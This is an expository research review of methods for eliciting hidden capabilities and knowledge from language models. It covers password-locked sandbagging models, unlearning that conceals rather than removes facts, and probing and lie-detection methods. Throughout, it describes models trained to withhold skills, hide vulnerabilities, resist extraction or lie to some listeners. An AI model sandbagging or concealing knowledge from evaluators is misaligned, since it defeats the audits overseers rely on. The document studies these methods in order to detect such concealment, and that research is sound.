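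Both forms of prompting beat both forms of fine-tuning on the password locks. In one form, the evaluator starts the reply with a few words that commit the model to stating the correct answer, and the model continues from there. The success of such a simple method suggests that these locks were weak against prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues' maths lock had resisted prompting with solved examples, so the ranking of extraction methods depends partly on the lock.

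Fine-tuning may also have done poorly because it had too few demonstrations. The paper's main experiments used four. If this comparison did too, fine-tuning had far less data than the few hundred examples it needed on MMLU in the 2024 experiments. The results of fine-tuning also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points over five attempts at fully fine-tuning the password-locked base model. An evaluator who made only one attempt could easily have underestimated or overestimated the method.

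Circuit-breaking doesn't have a consistent effect either. In the table, fully fine-tuning the base model worked better on the circuit-broken version than on the plain lock, although circuit-breaking is supposed to make extraction harder. But in *Reference-Grafting*'s own circuit-broken models, fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the gap. Those models still had the skill, since with the password they scored within four percentage points of the original, and removing the added weights that did the circuit-breaking brought back the ordinary lock. Without a password, an evaluator could not have distinguished fine-tuning's failure to recover the skill from a real lack of it.

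The choice of measurement can also make an extractor look better than it is. On a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues released, one form of steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers compared only the probabilities of the answer letters. But when the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and steering recovered only 35% of the gap once they required coherent text.

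### Why steering first failed

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* proposes that form of steering and shows that the first verdict on steering depended partly on the method Hofstätter and colleagues used. They had added a fixed vector to the activations. The newer method first measures the average difference between a model's activations when it answers honestly and when it withholds what it knows. Then, in a few chosen layers, it sets the activations along that direction to their honest value.

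In one small model, the locked state was at about −28 along this direction and the unlocked state at about +68. As the researchers raised the value, accuracy stayed low until roughly +31, around 60% of the way, and then rose sharply. Raising it only to +10 would have had almost no effect, and an evaluator might have concluded that steering was useless or that the model lacked the skill. Setting the value to +68 unlocked the model. Across the eleven password-locked models, the method recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap, about as much as fine-tuning.

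However, the researchers found the honest value by recording activations with the password in the prompt, and an auditor who had the password wouldn't need to steer the model. When the researchers built the reference without any password, the method recovered only about 28% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge. Their result is good evidence about how these locks work, but much weaker evidence that an auditor could use the method on a model she didn't lock herself.

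The method also helps explain why unlocking spreads between subjects. A direction measured on school science questions unlocked hidden knowledge of hazardous biology, and vice versa. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a direction from another subject recovered 98% of the gap on average, compared with 99% for one from the same subject. The direction seems to represent whether the model is withholding an answer, not which answer. But a direction measured on a model that had only been told to underperform recovered about 0% of the gap in a model locked by fine-tuning, so an extractor fitted to one kind of concealment may be useless against another.

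### How far a password lock resembles real concealment

Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons their locked models may be easier to unlock than a model with a naturally hidden skill. The most important, at least for their results with single demonstrations, is that they had made the hidden skill unusually salient. To lock a model on programming, they trained it on about 1,500 problems eight times over, each time with a good answer after the password and a poor one without it. The model had therefore just trained on some 12,000 good programs, so a demonstration only had to move it back to behaviour it had practised very recently.

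A skill that nobody has practised with the model may be much further from its ordinary answers, perhaps appearing in one reply out of 10,000 or only when the model combines several abilities it learned separately. Greenblatt and colleagues say that such skills may need many more demonstrations, so their results are less informative about accidental failures to bring out a skill than about deliberate sandbagging. They suggest locking behaviour that the original model produces only occasionally, or skills that emerge from simpler ones without direct training.

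The lock is also very simple, since the model answers well if the password is present and badly if it isn't. The researchers also tried replacing the password with a change of language and notation, so that one model solved maths problems well in English with standard mathematical typesetting but badly in Spanish with formulas in plain text. Fine-tuning on a few good solutions in Spanish unlocked it. This makes it unlikely that the results depend on a literal password, but the model could still follow the rule by checking one obvious feature of the prompt. A model with goals of its own might instead take into account who was asking, what the answer was for and whether anyone could check it.

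The task was probably unusually easy for reward-based training as well. The researchers had trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, so even its poor answers imitated good ones, and it sometimes produced a good one. A model that hid a skill more thoroughly might never produce a good answer for the training to reward. None of these models was built to resist fine-tuning, but a developer who wanted to deceive auditors could try to build one that was.

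Finke and colleagues took up that last point and trained models to keep withholding software vulnerabilities despite prompting and some kinds of further training. They argue that a model organism that reveals what it hides after a few prompts is weak evidence of whether an extractor would work on a more capable model. They rate earlier password-locked models as not robust to training. If they are right, fine-tuning succeeded on those models partly because their locks were easy to remove. But a harder lock can damage the skill it is meant to hide, and then a failed extraction is no evidence about how well the extractor works. They therefore checked whether vulnerabilities missing from the models' answers still appeared in their private reasoning.

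## Recall of facts the extractor never supplied

When fine-tuning raises the score of an ordinary, unlocked model, the demonstrations may have taught it the answers. If the knowledge consists of separate facts, an evaluator can rule this out by training the model on some of them and testing it on others that nobody could infer from the training facts.

Suppose, for example, that a model learned random birth years for 100 invented people, and its developer then tried to delete them. The model now does no better than guessing on four-option questions about those years. An evaluator fine-tunes it on the right answers for 80 of the people and asks about the other 20. If it gets 18 right, luck isn't a plausible explanation, since guessing would do that well less than twice in a billion attempts. The 80 answers can't explain it either, because one person's random birth year carries no information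 about another's. So the model's weights must already have contained information about the other 20, and the fine-tuning only made the model use it.

With this design, the evaluator can train for as long as she likes without having to measure how many bits the training supplied, because none of those bits concern the people she asks about.

### What unlearning leaves in the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used this design to find out whether unlearning removes knowledge or conceals it. Their definition of removal is strict. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the training data said so. If unlearning really removes the date, the weights that come out of it should not be predictably different in the two cases. Formally,

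I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning procedure, and I the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a language model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by retraining the model on some facts and testing it on the rest. They mainly used Llama 3 8B and four sets of questions. Three sets tested facts from pre-training: one covered the years of major 20th-century events, one came from the MMLU exam, and one came from WMDP, a benchmark of fairly harmless questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The fourth paired random names with random birth years, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. Each time, they retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others.

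Making the facts independent took some work. WMDP included near-duplicates, such as two questions about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep, and puzzles built from a single template. An aggressive filter left only 785 of its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. For MMLU, the researchers grouped the subjects into broad categories with little in common, then trained on some categories and tested on another.

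The experiments covered three unlearning methods. Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on the facts to be forgotten, making the right answers less likely, while training normally on other text. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disturbs the activations that the unwanted material produces and tries to preserve the rest. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. The main results cover only models that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other knowledge.

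For facts from pre-training, retraining restored at least 88% of the original accuracy, whichever unlearning method the researchers had used. They calculated this rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original scored 80%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. A model that knew nothing would still score 25% by guessing, for a rate of 31%. Counting only accuracy above guessing, the recovery in this example would be about 83%. The researchers also used the test questions to choose the best training settings, which inflates the result slightly. But the gains are far too large for guessing or the choice of settings to change the conclusion that most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

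Retraining on some facts helps recover others only if the model conceals them in a similar way. To test a harder case, Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed them by changing only the second half, so the birthdays had to still be in the model. During the suppression, they also trained the model to keep answering about other random people, so that it couldn't just hide birthdays in general. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

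*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning unlearned models on WMDP's biology material also restored their forgotten knowledge of cybersecurity, which that material is unlikely to have taught them.

### Facts added by fine-tuning

The results were different for birthdays the model had learned by fine-tuning. After RMU, retraining still recovered most of them. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to what guessing would produce. To check that the facts were independent of one another, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best score on the test set was 31.2%. They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse, though they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts.

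If that is right, researchers who teach a model invented facts and then delete them will overestimate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pre-training. TOFU, one of the most widely used benchmarks, works this way, using questions about fictitious authors.

An earlier version of the birthday result was wrong. A few names appeared more than once in the data with different birthdays, and retraining seemed to recover the deleted information after all three methods. When a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the methods, gradient difference and wrong answers. It isn't clear why a few duplicates had such a large effect, but they made a supposedly independent set misleading.

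In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the outcome also depends on how a developer applies a method. They fine-tuned unlearned TOFU models on some of the forgotten authors and asked about others. The models recovered 2.5% of the answers about the other authors under one group of gradient-difference settings and 80% under another. For RMU, the figures were 0% and 69.5%. So unlearning can at least come close to removing facts added by fine-tuning, but an evaluator can't tell from the method's name whether it has.

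### Models that never saw the material

Seeing how a model learns facts it really lacks helps us recognise when another model is concealing them. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built models that lacked such facts by removing text about potentially dangerous biology before pre-training. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage.

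The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific papers about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which five examples of material the model was meant to keep raised an RMU model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. Five examples are too few to teach that much biology, so the RMU model must still have held the knowledge.

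Fine-tuning on unrelated text distinguishes missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge even more clearly. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on Wikipedia articles, scores on the missing biology did not change. The same training quickly undid circuit-breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations on chosen subjects.

The filtered models could still understand the subject. They lacked the facts, but they did well on questions about it when given a passage that contained the answer.

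Two other groups measured how much fine-tuning it takes to match a model trained on unfiltered data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained small models on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology to catch up, while models trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million. They also tested a method that confines biology to a reserved set of weights during training and then sets those weights to zero. That model needed 92 million tokens, as many as the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. A developer can therefore remove knowledge that a model was exposed to, at least if she plans for it before training.

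Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did the same with medicine. After RMU, the model's loss on medical text fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while in filtered models it fell gradually. This is roughly the difference one would expect between reviving knowledge and teaching it. However, the size of the gap depended heavily on the filter. A model trained without individual medical tokens needed 13 times as much fine-tuning as the RMU model, but one trained without whole medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much. Document filters miss medical passages inside other documents, so the second model had probably learned some medicine already. A filtered model is therefore a good baseline only if its filter removes most of the relevant text, and few evaluators could afford to pre-train a filtered copy of a leading model.

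### Forgotten facts in the activations

Researchers can also look for forgotten facts without retraining the model. Song and colleagues examined 398 unlearned TOFU models, using a method that translates activations in the middle layers into the words they push the model towards. They asked questions that implied a forgotten author without giving the name, and checked whether part of the name was among the top ten words even though the model never wrote it. They scaled the results so that the original model scores 1 and a model never trained on those authors scores 0. The median score for the unlearned models was 0.69, and 85% of them scored above 0.

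Models with higher scores needed fewer steps of fine-tuning to recover (a rank correlation of −0.70), but the scores were no better than chance at predicting which facts would come back. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disables a shared route for retrieving facts and leaves the individual facts in place, which would explain why retraining on some facts restores others. When they trained models to lower the score directly, it fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that fine-tuning revived rose from 28% to 39%, so the training had made the facts harder for the score to detect.

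In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained decoders to produce written answers from the activations at each layer. They trained the decoders on 80% of the questions whose answers the models were meant to forget and held out the other 20% for testing. One question asked in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the decoders produced the correct year, 2005, from an earlier layer of each. Across three benchmarks, the decoders recovered a good deal of information that no longer appeared in the models' answers.

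This result is suggestive, but the researchers report no comparison with a model that never saw the material, which would show how much of the result comes from the decoder. TOFU has 20 questions about each forgotten author, so if questions about one author were in both the training and test sets, the decoder could have learned about that author in training.

### When the facts are less independent than they look

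Feng and colleagues ran that kind of control for fine-tuning. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly. The model could not have known anything about those authors, so the gain must have come from something the questions had in common.

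Multiple-choice questions often contain clues to the right answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for guessing. A model could learn that trick from the training questions and apply it to the test questions. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a separate test in which the model never saw the options side by side. They also fine-tuned filtered models on documents full of deliberate errors about biology, and the models' scores often rose. Because false information couldn't have taught the models the right answers, the researchers suspect that the documents helped them exploit clues in the questions.

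Prompts can also supply answers. Feng and colleagues discuss an attack that searches for a string of 100 tokens to put before every question, and raises an unlearned model's score on WMDP biology to about 55%. They calculate that the string can hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than it would take to encode enough correct answers to reach that score. That capacity alone doesn't show that the string contains the answers, because the search used fewer than ten questions. But the search also compares the unlearned model's activations with those of the original model, which still has the knowledge, so some of that knowledge could have entered the string through the comparison. The gain was also narrow. In Feng and colleagues' own test of the attack, the model scored 53.9% when it chose a letter and only 26.3% when it had to write the answer out.

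### When nothing comes back

A high score on the test facts is stronger evidence that a model knows them than a low score is that it doesn't. Deeb and Roger point out that if each fact were hidden in a different part of the model's weights, retraining on some might not reveal the others.

Unlearning can also damage a model so badly that it can't answer anything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes three versions of Llama-3.1-8B damaged this way, which regained at most 1.2 percentage points on the forgotten material after fine-tuning. This is weak evidence that the facts were erased, because a model that can't answer ordinary questions couldn't report them even if they had survived. A damaged version of Zephyr-7B regained 16.5 points, but its accuracy on general questions also rose, from 26% to 55%. The fine-tuning had partly repaired the whole model, so the gain isn't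 good evidence that unlearning had hidden those facts in particular. An evaluator can catch both problems by testing general knowledge before and after fine-tuning.

### Skills

Unlike birthdays, the answers to held-out tests of a skill can be worked out from the training examples. The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on 57 correct sums and testing it on 24 others. A model that gets the 24 right has done more than memorize the 57 answers, but it may have learned the rule from them, so its success doesn't show that it could add beforehand.

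Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test doesn't cover skills such as programming, because it is hard to find training problems that share little with the test problems. They therefore removed skill-based questions from WMDP. An evaluator who wants to test a skill has to use comparisons instead, such as giving the same 57 sums to a similar model that has never learned to add.

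## Probes: reading an answer or working it out

Probing raises a similar difficulty, because a probe also learns from examples. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model computes 17 × 24 before it answers. She trains a probe on the model's activations for thousands of multiplications, and the probe then gets new ones right. Its accuracy would be the same whether the activations contain the product, 408, or only the two original numbers, which the probe has learned to multiply.

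Many researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which only compute weighted sums. Others use small neural networks, because a model may represent a property in a form that no weighted sum can pick out. Much of this debate has been about probes for grammar, which typically label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb.

### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much a probe can learn by itself. Their real task was to label each word of English text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that it kept wherever it appeared, so if "dog" got the label for past-tense verbs, every "dog" in the text was labelled that way. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by identifying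 the word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with these results in per cent:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

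Replacing the linear probe with the larger network raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the random one. A probe that can memorise so many arbitrary labels could also have memorised the usual part of speech of most words. This doesn't prove that it did, but it makes its 97.3% accuracy on the real task weaker evidence about ELMo. The same concern applies to the linear probe, which also learned most of the random labels.

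Judging probes by selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make words easier to identify, which helps a probe memorise.

If that is right, control accuracy depends partly on the model. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running a control task on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Control accuracy was lower on the random copy, falling from 69.6% to 45.7% for a small-network probe and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear one. It should have stayed the same if it reflected only the probe's own learning. A probe can therefore look unselective just because the model represents words clearly.

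Li and colleagues also tried replacing the probe with a trained prefix, a sequence of numerical pseudo-words placed before the input. Its control accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7%. The prefix had the worst selectivity of the three methods. But with the random model, it scored only 13.1% on the real labels, barely more than the 12.6% from always choosing the most common label, which suggests that the prefix learns very little by itself. The random model may be too lenient a control here, though, because a prefix works only through the model, and a random network may be unable to use one.

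### Whether processing can add information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, deny that there is any difference between extracting a property and learning the task. They begin by defining the aim of probing as measuring the mutual information between the activations, R, and the property, T. Every probe gives a lower bound on it:

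I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − the probe's average loss

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, before anyone looks at the activations. For English parts of speech, it was 3.61 bits. With activations from the language model BERT, the probe's loss was 0.23 bits, so the activations contained at least 3.38 bits of information about the part of speech. A better probe has a lower loss and so gives a tighter bound. On this view, a researcher should always use the best probe she can train, however complex it is.

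The next premise is the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't increase the information it contains about anything else. A fixed model computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues then assume that different sentences never produce exactly the same activations. One could then, in principle, recover the sentence from the activations, so the model hasn't lost any information.

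The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, so researchers using a perfect probe would learn about English but not about BERT.

The deduction is sound, but it applies equally to a network with random weights, provided that each sentence still gets its own activations. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a trained model from an untrained one, which means it doesn't measure what the model has learned. So we should give up the first premise, that probing aims to measure mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues come close to this view when they urge researchers to study how easily a probe can extract a property. Their results also support it. In theory, BERT's activations can't contain less information about a word's part of speech than a fixed list of numbers for that word. But in six of eleven languages, the estimate for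 BERT was slightly lower, because real probes are imperfect and learn from limited data.

The argument is also less troubling for facts than for grammar. A probe might work out a part of speech or the product of two numbers from the input, but it can't work out an invented person's random birth year from the name. The name determines the year mathematically, but only someone who already has the list of names and birth years can use that. So, as with fine-tuning, a researcher can test the probe on people left out of its training.

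### How easily a probe can extract the answer

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction with the same story of Alice and Bob that excess description length uses. This time both have the model's activations, and they train a probe on them instead of training the model. Alice sends the labels in blocks, and after each block they retrain the probe on everything sent so far. The total number of bits is

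L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the number of examples in the first block, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. In their experiment there were 45 labels and about 950,000 words. The first block had about 950 words and cost log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits per word, or some 5,200 bits, because there was no trained probe yet. If the activations show the property plainly, the probe learns it from the early blocks and the rest are cheap.

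On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers reached 97.5% accuracy on the real labels and 91.9% on random ones. The description lengths differed much more, at 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. On the layer below, which represents each word without its context, accuracy was higher for the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%). A probe needs context to tell whether "love" is a noun or a verb, but not to recall a label that never changes. The real labels still took fewer bits on that layer, 173 kilobits against 302.

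Description length was also more stable than accuracy when Voita and Titov changed the size of the probe. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that it still depends on the type of probe and the dataset. It therefore measures how easily a particular kind of learner can extract the property.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make that dependence part of the definition. They first choose a class of readers, V, such as all linear probes. The usable information that X gives this class about Y is

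I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that any reader in the class can achieve without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve with X. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information.

When the class of allowed predictors is limited, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted coded messages, which contain as much information, in the ordinary sense, about the enemy's plans as the plain text does. But a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing until somebody deciphers them. Cryptographers similarly treat knowledge as relative to computing power.

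Something similar can happen inside a network. Suppose two units each hold a random 0 or 1, and the property is whether they differ. Together the units determine the answer, so they contain one bit of information about it. But the answer is "yes" half the time whichever value either unit has, and no weighted sum of the two does better than guessing, so the usable information for a linear probe is zero. If the next layer compares the two values and stores the result in a single unit, the same probe gets the full bit, because the network has made the comparison that the probe couldn't, without adding any information.

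This answers the argument from the data-processing inequality, because a trained network can differ from a random one in usable information even when both have the same total information. It doesn't settle which class of probes to use. Success with a weaker class is better evidence that the model, rather than the probe, worked out the answer, but a weaker class also misses more. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can have high total information about a property but little usable information if it encodes the property in a very nonlinear way.

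### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A property can be easy to extract and still play no part in the model's answers. Belinkov describes an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy on models trained on data in which some grammatical property always had the same value. The property couldn't have helped these models with their task, but probes could still learn to predict it from their activations.

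To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it and see what changes. In amnesic probing, they take the direction w that a linear probe has found and subtract from the activations h the part that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), removing the component of h along w leaves (0, 4). If the model then does worse at a task, it was probably relying on the information in that direction, though the removal may also have damaged something else. If its performance doesn't change, the model may have a second copy of the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends following up a successful probe with a test like this or with activation patching, which copies the relevant part of the activations from one input to another to see whether the output changes accordingly.

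Researchers can use a probe to extract a fact whether or not the model ever uses it, but to predict what the model will do, they need to know that it uses the fact.

### Truth probes without labels

A truth probe is supposed to detect whether a statement is true according to the model, and related probes rank a model's candidate answers. These probes would be most valuable for questions that people can't answer, but nobody has labels for those questions to train the probes on.

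Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels in a method called contrast-consistent search. They turned each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and trained a probe to give each text a probability, p⁺ and p⁻, that minimised

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. Burns and colleagues expected that few features of a model's activations besides truth would fit this pattern.

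Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss using any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for the rest. Both terms of the loss would be zero for every question, even though the outputs don't depend on the correct answers. The theorem doesn't show that training would produce such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. In practice, the outcome depends on which features are most prominent in the activations.

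So the researchers added prominent features to the prompts. They asked the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of them separated the two words perfectly instead. When the prompt included a character's opinion of the review, the probes predicted that opinion. In a subtler test, the examples in the prompt showed a character who misclassified every text about a company because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave the answer she would have given.

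These probes may not have found an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe in the film-review test may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched the one earlier in the prompt. Even then, the method would still have failed to find the truth. Probes trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations did contain the right answers, but nothing in the training without labels favoured those answers over the distractions.

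### Models that answer wrongly on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether labels from easy, trustworthy cases are enough. They fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. In one task, the model had to accept a sum for Bob if its first digit was one too high, as in 23 + 45 = 78. The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's output agree. On Bob's prompts they differ, and a probe's predictions could match either the truth or the model's output.

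In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the truth. The researchers scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. When trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for Bob's answers and 0.87 for Alice's, which is about 75% of the gap. In later layers, however, probes sometimes tracked the model's false output instead.

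Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap on the hard questions after training on Alice's easy prompts, but only 15% after training on all the prompts together, which is how its inventors intended it to be used.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) explains why training a probe only on honest cases is risky. In the experiment, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and training rewards the model for telling the truth to an ally and lying to a rival. With an ally, the true answer and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so the labels don't distinguish them and a probe trained only on those cases could be detecting either. With a rival, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for one is exactly 1 minus its AUROC for the other.

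On a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to the rival every time, this probe scored 0.006 for truth at the final layer, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had hidden or discarded the truth. In several of Jayabahu's models, the ally-only probe also scored 1.000 for truth at earlier layers, which agrees with Mallen and colleagues' findings.

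The second probe had labels for the rival cases and about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The probe probably didn't work out the bit from the prescribed answer and the listener's identity, because that requires checking whether two values differ, which a linear probe can't do. But the prompt states the bit outright, so the probe may have found a copy of it.

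Probes can still confuse truth with other properties after more varied training. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier truth and lie probes on models playing characters such as flat-earthers, and then on three sets of examples in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one set, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to prefer "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, to "[11]". Every probe failed at least one of the three sets, and many strongly tracked instruction-following or how likely the text was. A simple linear probe passed all three after training on elementary facts, including true answers that broke instructions.

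*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, but a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary kinds of true and false statement. Probes trained on all the kinds together worked well on each. These models therefore seem to have a direction that tracks truth fairly generally, but probes trained on narrow data often miss it. The deception probes in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game faced a harder problem because the testers didn't know which models were sandbagging.

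### When a probe finds nothing

Belinkov quotes early papers that took a probe's failure to mean that the model didn't represent a property. Few specialists would say that now. Barez and colleagues list this inference among the inappropriate uses of probing, and Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, says that a failed linear probe shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable where the researcher looked.

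A larger probe might succeed where a linear one fails, as with the two units whose values have to be compared. Probing another layer might also give a different result. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes findings that the truth of a statement is linearly readable in early to middle layers, and that in later layers this information is either lost or no longer linearly separable. A researcher who probed only the last layer might conclude that the model had never represented it.

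The training data matter just as much. Jayabahu tested two probes on one wording of the instructions in his game, one trained on that wording and the other on a different wording. Both were perfectly accurate on allies, but on the same rival cases the first scored 0.080 for truth and the second 0.986. The first probe's results on allies did not reveal this problem.

A probe's failure is more informative if the same kind of probe succeeds elsewhere. In another version of the game, the prompt didn't state the bit, so the model had to infer it. A linear probe trained on both allies and rivals stayed at chance through layer 16, but such probes reached 0.87 and 0.96 in two tests of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B. The early failure suggests that the probe couldn't infer the bit on its own from the prompt, and that the model hadn't yet put the answer in a form a linear probe could read.

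## Knowledge a model holds but does not state

A model may rank the right answer above the wrong ones and still almost never write it. It may also use a fact in its replies but deny knowing it when asked. Sometimes the model doesn't have the fact, and the probe that reads its activations supplies it. These cases can look alike because in each one an extractor produces an answer that the model didn't give.

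### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A single reply is a poor measure of what a model knows, because it depends on the wording of the question and on how the software picks each word. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked instead at how a model ranks many candidate answers. Their measure needs a scorer, which is any procedure that uses the model to give each answer a number. According to that scorer, the model's knowledge of a fact is

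K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

The full definition averages K over every wording of the question, although the experiment used only one wording each.

An external scorer uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to output text, while an internal scorer can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal scorer yields a clearly higher average K than every external scorer.

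One test question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores from Gemma-2-9B for two right and three wrong answers (the paper lists a fourth wrong one, Stellantis):

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
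| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

Two right and three wrong answers make six pairs. Ranked by the model's probability of writing each answer, "Volvo" is above "BMW Group" and "BMW engines", and "Volvo Buses" is above none of the wrong answers, so K is 2/6. When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was correct, "Volvo Buses" scored higher than two wrong answers and tied with the third, which doesn't count, and "Volvo" scored higher than one, so K is 3/6. The probe ranked all six pairs correctly, so K is 1, but it gave even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right. Applying a cut-off of 0.5 to each answer separately would have rejected all five.

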